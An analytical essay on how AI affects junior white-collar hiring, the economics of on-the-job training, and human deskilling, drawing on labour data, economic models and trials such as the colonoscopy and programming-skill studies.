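In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown's (2026) summary in *1m+ missing jobs*, the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–19 growth trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

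The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the choice of trend. Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier put it at about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. That estimate extended the 1.9% annual growth of 2015–19, a period without a recession, whereas the newer one uses a trend that starts before the 2008 financial crisis. The earlier estimate also seems to include more jobs, since it treats 3 million as 8% of the total expected on trend. Neither trend line is a forecast of what would have happened without AI.

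AI can't have started the decline. The core white-collar industries were adding 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have lost 19,000 a month since, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), and the Census figures show that few businesses were using AI in 2023. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also dates the start of the losses to long before AI posed much of a threat to jobs. The Burning Glass report mentions interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, although its subtitle is about "how AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

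AI may well be helping to prolong the decline. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was between 3% and 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while across the whole economy it was almost unchanged. That difference is more relevant to AI than the 1.5 million figure, and much smaller than the headline suggests. If the share in an industry had averaged 20%, it would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

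### Graduates and vacancies in autumn 2026

*Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper published in September 2026, compares new graduates by how exposed their subject of study is to AI. Most graduates in the most exposed subjects still found work, but their initial employment rate fell by five percentage points. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries.

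The share of US jobs standing vacant rose from 4% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026, the highest since May 2024. Irwin reports that finance and professional services led the increase, contrary to the expectation that AI would keep shrinking these industries. But the hiring rate didn't rise with the vacancy rate. Firms may take a few months to fill the posts. Wiles and Horton (2025) suggest another possibility, that AI makes job advertisements so easy to produce that employers post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

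These figures also cover vacancies at every level, so the recovery may do little for beginners. Even posts that employers label entry-level may be out of reach. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the consultancy PwC as saying that employers are asking for more senior skills in these roles. The number of entry-level vacancies could therefore hold steady while firms hire fewer people with no experience.

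The ADP data for spring 2026 show no turnaround. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 3.8% lower in April than a year earlier. In the same occupations, employment fell 1.7% among 31- to 34-year-olds and rose 2% among 35- to 40-year-olds. If the recovery in vacancies reaches beginners, it should appear in the monthly updates to these figures during 2027.

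### Is the decline feeding on itself?

The first question of the three-part test is whether using AI lowers the capacity to do without it. So far, firms have mostly kept that capacity, because the number of experienced people in exposed occupations has grown. An insurer that stopped hiring trainee claims handlers in 2023 could still process its claims without AI in 2026, though more slowly. Hiring fewer juniors threatens the later supply of experts, but how much depends on how people learn these jobs and whether they can enter them another way. To the extent that AI caused the decline in junior hiring, its use has not yet lowered firms' capacity to work without it, but may do so later.

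There is no direct evidence on the second question, whether a shortage of juniors leads firms to use more AI. The widening of the gap from 15% to 19% doesn't establish such a feedback loop, because AI also became more capable and more widely used over the same period. If firms hired fewer trainees each time the models improved, the gap would widen in the same way without any feedback.

To detect feedback, researchers would need to find firms that lost their juniors for reasons unrelated to AI. Changes in interest rates, which make it hard to measure AI's effect on hiring, would be useful here. Suppose two similar insurers each took on 50 trainees a year until 2022. One had borrowed heavily and stopped recruiting for two years when interest rates rose, while the other carried on. If a lack of trained staff drives delegation, the indebted insurer should now be giving more of its claims work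 to language models than the other does, even after its finances have recovered. If the two use models equally, the missing trainees made no difference.

Such a study needs data on staffing and AI use at the same firms. That should be feasible, since Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) have studied firms' spending on AI alongside changes in their workforces. It would also help to know whether firms without trainees gave the work to models, contractors or senior staff.

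The third question is whether resuming junior hiring costs firms more than continuing it would have. Researchers could compare how long vacancies stay open, what firms pay, and how soon new recruits can work unsupervised at firms that resume junior hiring and at firms that never cut it. The few employers that have announced larger graduate intakes may eventually provide some cases.

If years of weak junior hiring were making experienced people scarce, salaries could show it earlier, because firms would have to pay more to hire them from competitors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that starting pay for older recruits has risen modestly faster in jobs exposed to AI than elsewhere, which is consistent with a developing shortage. But among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, and employers worried about replacing them would presumably have offered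 them more.

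## Training and the supply of future experts

Most professionals learn partly by doing routine work for someone more skilled. A trainee lawyer who checks contracts for a partner learns which clauses worry the partner and why. If a language model does the checking, the firm has less reason to hire the trainee, and in ten years it may have nobody who can tell when the model has missed something. Economists have modelled how this could happen. There is less evidence from real firms, because people who would have started work in 2024 would still be fairly junior today.

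### How juniors pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere. If a bank spends two years teaching an analyst to value companies, a rival can hire the analyst away for a slightly higher salary without paying for the training. The analyst gains the most from the training but usually can't afford it, and lenders can't repossess expertise if the analyst doesn't repay a loan.

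Professional firms get around this by having juniors earn money for them while they learn. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour, which more than covers the associate's salary. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019) show in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* that under the most profitable arrangement, apprentices work inefficiently hard for little or no pay, since they have only their labour to offer in exchange for training.

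Firms also have a reason to teach slowly, because a fully trained junior can leave. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, work out the most profitable pace. In a simplified version of their argument, an expert produces $b$ a year, juniors get only basic pay until their training ends after $T$ years, and everyone discounts the future at a rate $r$. Juniors stay only if they would gain nothing by leaving early with what they already know. The firm can satisfy this condition by letting their output grow at the rate $r$:

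$$x(t) = b\,e^{-r(T-t)}$$

The discounted value of everything a junior produces for the firm is then $bTe^{-rT}$, which is largest when $T = 1/r$. With training of that length, a junior starts out producing $b/e$, where $e$ is Euler's number, about 2.72. So the firm first teaches juniors enough to do about 37% of an expert's work, without asking for anything in return, then teaches them the rest in exchange for their work.

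Suppose an expert is worth $100,000 a year to a law firm beyond basic pay, and the discount rate is 20%. A trainee is worth about $37,000 a year at first and takes five years to reach $100,000, and the whole apprenticeship is worth $184,000 to the firm. Garicano and Rayo consider such apprenticeships inefficiently long, so shorter training isn't necessarily a bad sign.

### What AI does to the bargain

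A trainee can't pay with work that a model does almost for free. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add this to their theory. Juniors now have to know enough to outperform the AI before they are any use to the firm, but AI may also make a fully trained expert more productive. The expertise leverage ratio compares the two effects. It divides the output of a fully trained graduate by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. (Another version of the paper divides by the output of AI working alone.)

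When the ratio is above $e$, meaning AI can do less than 37% of an expert's work, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI, and training takes as long as it did. Even without AI, the firm would have trained juniors to that 37% level for free, so it doesn't have to give away any more knowledge than before. When the ratio is below $e$, it has to give away more, which leaves less to exchange for labour.

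The law firm might find itself on either side of this threshold:

| | Before AI | AI does simple tasks | AI does most tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's output per year | $100,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Output of a novice who just beats AI | – | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Expertise leverage ratio | – | 4 | 1.2 |
| Trainee's output at the start | $37,000 | $44,000 | $100,000 |
| Length of training | 5 years | 5 years | 11 months |
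| Value of a trainee to the firm | $184,000 | $221,000 | $91,000 |

If it costs $100,000 to recruit a trainee and bring them up to the starting level, the firm gains from hiring trainees in the first two cases but loses money in the third. In the third case it would stop training people, even though an expert is still worth 20% more than a novice who can only just beat the AI.

A ratio above the threshold guarantees safety, but a ratio below it isn't an immediate disaster. In this example, a trainee remains worth more than before AI until the ratio drops to about 1.7. A real firm's ratio is also hard to know. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), a company would have to compare what a highly trained person produces with AI against what AI produces alone.

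Rayo suggests in the same article that trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, or that governments could offer grants and loans. Rayo would prefer that universities teach students enough to be more useful than AI from their first day on the job. This would reduce what firms spend on starting trainees, but universities would have to teach things that people now mostly learn at work.

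A collapse in training is most dangerous when AI is good enough to replace trainees but still needs experts to correct it. If AI could do everything an expert does, the collapse would matter less, because there would be little left worth teaching. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, Garicano worried that in ten or fifteen years the economy would lack people able to supervise AI. An individual firm has little reason to prevent this shortage, since it can hope to hire supervisors that other firms have trained.

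### Fewer places beside the best experts

Training can deteriorate even if firms hire as many juniors as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which each novice works for one expert, learns everything that expert knows, and then becomes an expert too. An expert needs more than one novice to produce anything, and there aren't enough novices for everyone, so only the better experts pass on their skills.

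In Ide's main example, each working expert needs 1.7 novices. The economy has equal numbers of novices and experts, so the top 59% of experts employ all the novices. Automation then reduces the requirement to 1.2. Every novice still has a job, but the top 83% of experts now share them. More novices learn from mediocre experts, and they have less to teach when their own turn comes. After $t$ periods, output compared with an economy that didn't automate is

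$$\frac{\tilde{Y}_t}{Y_t} \approx 1.41 \times 1.19 \times 0.84^{\,t}$$

The 1.41 is the gain from machines that do the work better than novices. The 1.19 comes from weaker experts who had been idle and can now find novices to work for them. The last term is the growing cost of worse mentoring. Output rises by 68% at first, but after three periods it is slightly lower than it would otherwise have been. Ide's discounting implies ten-year periods, so the early gains last about three decades.

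In this model, firms may automate too much because novices can't borrow against their future earnings to pay for training under a top expert. The result reverses if AI saves experts enough time. For example, a leading tax lawyer who needs half as many trainees per case but can run three times as many cases will train more people.

Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but acknowledges that it doesn't show where the affected juniors go. There are only anecdotal reports that graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. There is better evidence that mentors matter. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 company in which young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

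### How a hiring freeze could end by itself

A shortage of experienced staff might simply lead firms to start training again. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms that need juniors both to do work and to replace departing seniors. In the long run, the number of juniors per senior is

$$S = \frac{d_h}{q(1-d_l)}$$

Here $d_h$ and $d_l$ are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each period, and $q$ is the chance that a junior acquires a senior's skills. Productivity doesn't appear in the formula, so AI that only makes people more productive has no lasting effect on the ratio.

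It can still cause severe disruption before staffing settles. In one of their examples, a firm has 41 seniors and 43 juniors when AI makes the seniors 73% more productive and the juniors only 2%. The seniors can now do nearly all the work, so the firm keeps only about one junior. By the next period, many seniors have left with almost nobody to replace them, and the firm takes on 40 juniors. Its staff numbers swing before settling at about 29 seniors and 30 juniors.

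The ratio of juniors to seniors therefore falls and then recovers, so the decline does not reinforce itself. But both groups end up 30% smaller, because the model holds the total amount of work fixed. If cheaper legal advice led people to buy more of it, both groups would shrink less. The recovery also comes too late for those who would have started during the freeze, whom Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort".

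When AI helps juniors learn faster, the ratio of juniors to seniors falls permanently, because fewer juniors are needed to replace the seniors who leave. A smaller trainee intake therefore doesn't always mean a shortage of seniors later.

The main weakness of this model is that it assumes AI improves only once. When the firm in the model runs short of seniors, it has to hire juniors, whereas real firms will also have the option of buying better AI.

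### What firms have done since 2023

Graduate recruitment plans can change quickly, as they have at the accounting and consulting firm PwC. In September 2025, PwC aimed to cut 200 entry-level jobs as its UK chief looked to AI (Mousicos, 2025, *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*). In August 2026, its US chief said the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Two months later, the UK chief said in an interview that he expected the hiring of young people across professional services to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). The rest of the Big Four accounting firms are also rethinking how they train graduates (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*).

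In software, firms seem to have cut junior hiring most where AI can do the work juniors used to do. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) looks at hiring after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Junior hiring fell about 16% further in coding-heavy roles than in other technical roles, but there was no clear shift away from juniors across technical roles as a whole.

A firm that drops a trainee post because its software already does the work isn't acting on a forecast, so these cuts aren't necessarily anticipatory disinvestment. The most relevant survey, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), asked managers how the availability of AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Of those managers, 31.3% expected to hire fewer entry-level staff, 5.5% expected to hire more, and 63% expected no effect.

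Nearly a third of managers expect AI to reduce their junior intake, a larger share than the modest average job cuts in the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues might suggest. This does not show that firms are cutting training before they adopt the technology, because some of those managers may be planning around tools they already have, and others may never carry out their plans. A better test would compare firms that expect a lot from AI but hardly use it yet with similar firms that expect less. If the first group has cut its trainee intake more, the expectation itself is probably responsible.

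Hiring plans can also reverse within months. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites surveys by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which US employers planned in the autumn to cut hiring from the class of 2026 by 2.4%, but by spring planned to raise it by 5.6%. But entry-level job postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7%. Anticipatory disinvestment would be easier to undo if expectations changed this fast everywhere, though one improved hiring forecast won't bring back a student who has already chosen another career.

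There is less evidence on how much firms spend on training. IBM (2026) surveyed 1,500 heads of human resources, and 42% said their companies mainly reinvest the productivity gains from AI in "innovation or reskilling". Since that answer combines the two, we can't tell from it whether training budgets have grown. However, 46% named the erosion of skills among their top concerns.

### IBM's bet on juniors

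IBM, the best-known counterexample, plans to triple entry-level hiring in the US in 2026, across all its business units, according to its article *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*. Telecom Live's *IBM to triple hiring for entry-level roles in US, says HR head* calls this a sharp reversal, because in 2023 IBM's chief executive had expected AI to replace some of the same roles. Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, said that without new juniors, "the well simply dries up" in three to five years.

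Constantz reports in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* that IBM declined to give hiring figures, so it may be tripling a large intake or a very small one. Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026) adds that IBM counts career changers and people returning to work as entry-level, and that it cut its workforce of 270,000 by about 1% in 2025. IBM also sells AI products and advice on adopting them, so it benefits from the message that companies can adopt AI and still hire junior staff.

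LaMoreaux justified the plan by estimating that a company without its own juniors may have to pay a 30% premium to poach mid-level staff, who then need time to learn how the company works. If more firms stop training, that premium should rise and make training more attractive. But Becker's problem remains, because rivals can offer the same premium to the people IBM has just trained.

IBM has also changed what juniors do. LaMoreaux told an industry conference that an entry-level developer used to spend 34 hours a week coding and now spends time with clients, on marketing or on building new products. This might preserve the bargain by giving juniors work that AI can't easily replace. It could also leave them with too little coding experience to judge an AI's code later.

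Matt Beane, a researcher who advises companies on this problem, recommends scoring tasks by how much AI speeds them up and how much people learn from them. Firms would then automate tasks that teach little and keep people doing some of those that teach a lot. This is sensible, but keeping people on those tasks is expensive when AI could do them faster too.

Other employers make similar claims. IBM's article says that the consultancy McKinsey plans to increase its North American hiring by 12% and that the outsourcing firm Cognizant plans to recruit more beginners. It also cites a survey in which 67% of global chief executives said that AI was increasing their entry-level headcount. That result is hard to reconcile with the 5.5% of managers who expect AI to increase entry-level hiring, or with the fall in job advertisements. The managers' answers are probably the better guide, because chief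 executives have an obvious reason to sound reassuring about jobs.

### AI as a tutor

If juniors learned faster with AI, firms could train enough experts with fewer trainees. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) contrasts the decline in junior jobs with a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity by 34%. In the Epoch AI interview, Garicano adds that the agents seemed to have kept some of what they learned when the assistant was off. But juniors whom the tool trains well may still lose their jobs, because firms can later give the same work entirely to AI.

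Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil. The participants mostly decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result. Some asked it for explanations, refused to use code they didn't understand, or kept practising without it. But they also described learning less deeply, while employers increasingly wanted the critical judgement that deeper learning builds. These are impressions from a small group, many of them contacts of one of the researchers. Experiments that test people without AI give firmer evidence of what they retain.

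### When a shortage would appear

Software companies typically give a mid-level title to engineers with three to seven years' experience, and Garicano's missing supervisors would have ten to fifteen. Suppose a profession took on a fifth fewer trainees in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, then returned to normal. If nobody replaced them, the gap would move up through the profession like this:

| Experience | Shortage begins | Worst years | Shortfall at its worst |
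|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 years | 2027 | 2029–31 | 12% |
| 10 to 15 years | 2034 | 2036–39 | 10% |

The shortfalls are smaller than a fifth because each group also includes people who started in normal years. If careers last 40 years, the profession as a whole would be 1.5% smaller. Firms that need mid-level staff would find a gap of this size a nuisance, but most could manage by paying more or promoting people early. The problem becomes much more serious if intakes stay low. After five years of reduced hiring, the whole mid-level group would be a fifth smaller, and after a decade, the next trainees would begin to run short of people to learn from.

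Mid-career retraining could fill part of the gap. *The Capability Transfer* finds that experienced workers now dominate applications for entry-level roles, so some people are willing to start again. A bookkeeper who retrains as an auditor already knows how businesses hide their mistakes, and might reach mid-level faster than a graduate. Governments can help pay for this, as Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme does by refunding up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. But someone still has to teach these workers, and firms that reject graduates because AI does the routine work have the same reason to reject mid-career beginners.

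Better models could fill the gap sooner, since they improve much faster than people gain experience. Silicon Continent quotes a report that a technology company had stopped hiring anyone below mid-level because AI could do the lower-level tasks. By 2029, models may be doing much of the mid-level work too, so few firms would notice a shortage of mid-level staff. This would solve the staffing problem by making firms more dependent on AI, and fewer people would be able to take the work back.

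### Would a shortage lead to more delegation?

Firms could start to lose capacity to work without AI from about 2027, when the first of the missing trainees would have reached mid-level. Whether that increases the use of AI depends on what firms do when experienced staff become scarce. In Friebel and colleagues' model, firms hire juniors, which ends the shortage. If firms give the mid-level work to models instead, trainees lose more of the work that pays for their training, and the next shortage is worse. The evidence does not yet show which response is more common. Researchers could find out between 2027 and 2031 by comparing trainee intakes and AI spending at firms that have trouble filling mid-level posts.

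Resuming training would be slow, since a firm that starts again in 2029 would have to wait until at least 2032 for its own mid-level staff. It is less clear that resuming would cost more than never having stopped. Hiring staff from competitors at a 30% premium is expensive, but so is training people whose routine work no longer covers the cost. A firm could stop training for five years, pay the premium and still spend less than a competitor that trained people throughout, provided the competitor kept training people the firm could hire.

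## Loss of skill and of in-house expertise

A firm that keeps hiring and training people may still end up with staff who depend on a language model. Suppose three of its accountants give their tax computations to a model. The first did them by hand for fifteen years and has grown rusty. The second joined last year and never learned how. The third could still do them tomorrow, but can't face spending an afternoon on them.

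Three accountants who use AI equally often could differ in what they would need if the model failed. One whose skills were rusty would need some practice, and a newcomer who had never learned the work would need teaching from the beginning. One who could still do the work but was reluctant to would need only a good enough reason. Most of the careful research is about people like the newcomer.

### Experts who lose a skill

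The best-known evidence on experts comes from a single medical procedure, colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible polyps on the video as they appear. The six-point decline in unaided detection that Appiah cites comes from a study of such software by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study in detail. Four Polish clinics introduced the software but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

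The study did not randomise patients, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises several published objections. The patients seen before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled. The study may have been too small to show a fall in the detection of advanced growths, which are rarer, but its size explains the result for adenomas in general less well.

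The study closest to a replication is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), which followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's final detection rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

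The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the software, since they did no better with it than without it.

The Polish finding is less certain than its fame suggests, but the Norwegian trial doesn't refute it. The trial's margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as bad as the Polish result. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and all seven were still gaining experience, which could have hidden some decline.

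Neither study involved a language model. A doctor using polyp software still steers the camera and watches the video, whereas a lawyer who asks a model for a contract may not write a word of it. That should make language models worse for skills, but the tasks differ, so any prediction is uncertain. In the year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues, cancer specialists said things like "My intuition is rusting" and "I approve too quickly". But their system wasn't a language model either, and the researchers relied on interviews, workshops and observation of 42 staff, without measuring how well anyone planned unaided over time.

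According to Margondai and colleagues, the field evidence that using AI makes people less capable without it consists of the contested Polish study, research on pilots, and a set of small or correlational findings. For software engineering, where experienced people have used language models most heavily, they found only industry data and self-reports. It is impossible to determine from the published measurements whether experienced programmers' unaided ability is declining badly or not at all.

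### Learners who never acquire it

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, which ran the trial, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, though news reports often call it a 17% drop. The paper gives a smaller average difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.

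The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The time saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on debugging. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Debugging is also the skill people need most when they supervise a model's code.

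Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Twelve programmers who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged less than 40%. Another twelve, who asked for explanations with the code or instead of it, averaged at least 65%. Seven of these asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They scored about as well as the programmers without AI and took slightly less time.

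The study doesn't establish that telling staff to ask better questions would solve the problem. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more able or curious ones may have chosen to ask for explanations. The patterns also come from tiny groups, and the best-scoring group had two people. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to learn even less from agents that need fewer instructions, though they didn't test this. That seems likely, since an agent leaves its user with less to think about.

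Larger trials have tested whether AI also makes people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online, of whom 1,058 were included in the analysis. In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

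That gap was too large because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass this cutoff with the AI's help. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test they took before they had access to the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points.

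The results on persistence are less consistent. In the first experiment, participants who had lost the AI chose to skip 20% of the problems, compared with 11% in the control group. In the better-designed second experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the reading experiment, they were 8% and 1%. Participants received a flat fee and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so someone annoyed at losing a helpful tool had little reason to keep trying. Skipping problems under these conditions may reflect mood more than whether people will persist with work they care about.

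Participants in the second experiment who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems unaided, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But participants who had access to the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. They were presumably more able or more motivated from the start, though a short pretest didn't detect it, and the same could be true of those who asked for hints.

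The trials by Liu and colleagues show that people who let a model solve problems miss the practice that the control group got. The researchers describe their results as evidence for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, but sessions of about 15 minutes can't support so large a claim, and they acknowledge they don't know whether the effects last for hours or build up over months.

A smaller trial suggests that students who use ChatGPT take in less to begin with but forget no faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had 55 Australian computing students write short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against the search group's 69%. But they answered fewer questions about the tasks correctly, both immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Some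 of the questions were about details of the submitted code, which are easier to remember for students who wrote it themselves.

### When practice with AI improves unaided work

A hasty reading of these trials would be that AI is bad for learning. But Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several others with very different results:

| Trial | Participants | What the AI did | Later performance without AI |
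|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school pupils, split between conditions | Answered maths questions freely | Exam scores 17% lower |
| The same trial | | Gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference |
| Barcaui | 120 students | Answered freely while they studied | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | Wrote text or explained concepts, as the user chose | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
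| Kumar and colleagues | 968 people | Commented on their attempts at empathic messages | 0.98 standard deviations higher on most measures |

An improvement of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average person past about 11% of the others, and most of it remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Kumar and colleagues' much larger improvement came from using the AI as a coach that never did the task while the learner practised.

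The same chatbot can therefore help or harm learners, depending on how much of the work it leaves to them. Fan considers this explanation the most likely but not established, because researchers have randomised what the AI offers but never how hard people think. School pupils who got only hints also did much better on the practice problems than those who got answers, so a more educational design needn't be less useful, although someone with a deadline will usually prefer the answer.

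Results from real jobs are also encouraging. Garicano points out that the customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond seem to have kept some of their gains during outages of their AI assistant. An outage is a fairly good test because the agents don't choose when it happens and are doing their normal work. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with polyp-spotting AI went on to do better colonoscopies, though it studied only six doctors.

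Outside experiments, most learners can get the answer if they want it. Fan cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. This evidence is observational, but it is hard to think of another change that would raise one kind of score and lower the other.

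The evidence on competitive programmers is more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice website that doesn't restrict AI, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more AI-reliant improved more slowly, unless they belonged to teams for two international contests that ban AI. Preparing for a contest without AI may give people a reason to use it for learning instead of for answers. The paper favours a different explanation, that the contests select people who already use AI to learn. If so, exams without AI would identify people who have the skill but wouldn't help others develop it.

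### People who would rather not work without AI

Many programmers share the accountant's reluctance. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI made experienced developers about 19% slower in early 2025. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with 57 developers, who typically had ten years' experience. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI.

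The experiment in METR (2026) partly broke down because the developers disliked having their tasks randomly assigned. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had left some tasks off their lists to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Another compared doing too much the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

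None of this suggests that the developers had forgotten how to program. METR attributes their behavior mainly to their expectation that AI would make them faster, and notes that it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It is unclear whether AI did make them faster. Developers who had also taken part in the first study were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but the true effect could be zero for either group. METR thinks the actual gains were probably larger, because the tasks missing from the study were the ones where AI helps most.

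Some programmers will break rules to avoid coding by hand. In a pilot study for their Trio experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings in the next pilot, about 25% still did. These were online workers paid a flat fee, which gave them a strong reason to finish quickly, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of programmers can't resist using AI.

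*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers, but its frequently quoted finding that 61.3% had come to rely more on AI comes from a separate survey of 62 developers. The figure is weaker than it appears because it represents only 38 people, and the researchers recruited respondents from a panel of people who already used AI tools. Nine respondents said they relied on AI less than before.

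The logs don't show developers giving up hand coding. Those who used the AI assistant typed more each month than the month before, and their increase was almost eight times that of developers who never used it. They also deleted far more. But the logs end in October 2024, before most developers had agents that could carry out a long task alone, so this may no longer be true.

Preference is the least worrying of the three effects because money or a rule can reverse it quickly. An employer can pay reluctant staff a bonus to do the work by hand, but a bonus won't quickly make a newcomer competent. People who avoid a task for years will eventually lose practice at it, though, so an accountant who is reluctant now may be rusty in a few years.

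### When the expertise belonged to the organisation

An organisation can lose expertise without anyone in it losing a skill. Suppose two engineers at an insurer understand the program that sets premiums, and each has a 15% chance of leaving each year. If neither teaches anyone else, the chance that both leave within three years is about 15%. With only one such engineer, the chance of losing the expertise is 39%. If a model wrote the program and nobody read the code, the firm never had the expertise.

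*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews a style of software development that produces this situation. Developers describe what they want and judge the result by running it, without reading the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named the practice in February 2025, recommending that people "forget that the code even exists". One developer, who later joined OpenAI and so may not be typical, described running about 100 agents on a single project without stopping to read what they wrote.

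Accounts like his show that some people work this way, but not how many firms depend on software that nobody on their staff understands. Michels and colleagues say the failures they collected have a similar limit, showing that a problem occurs but not how often. To prevent such problems, the Linux kernel's maintainers require contributors to label AI-assisted code, and the Rust project has banned "vibecoded" contributions.

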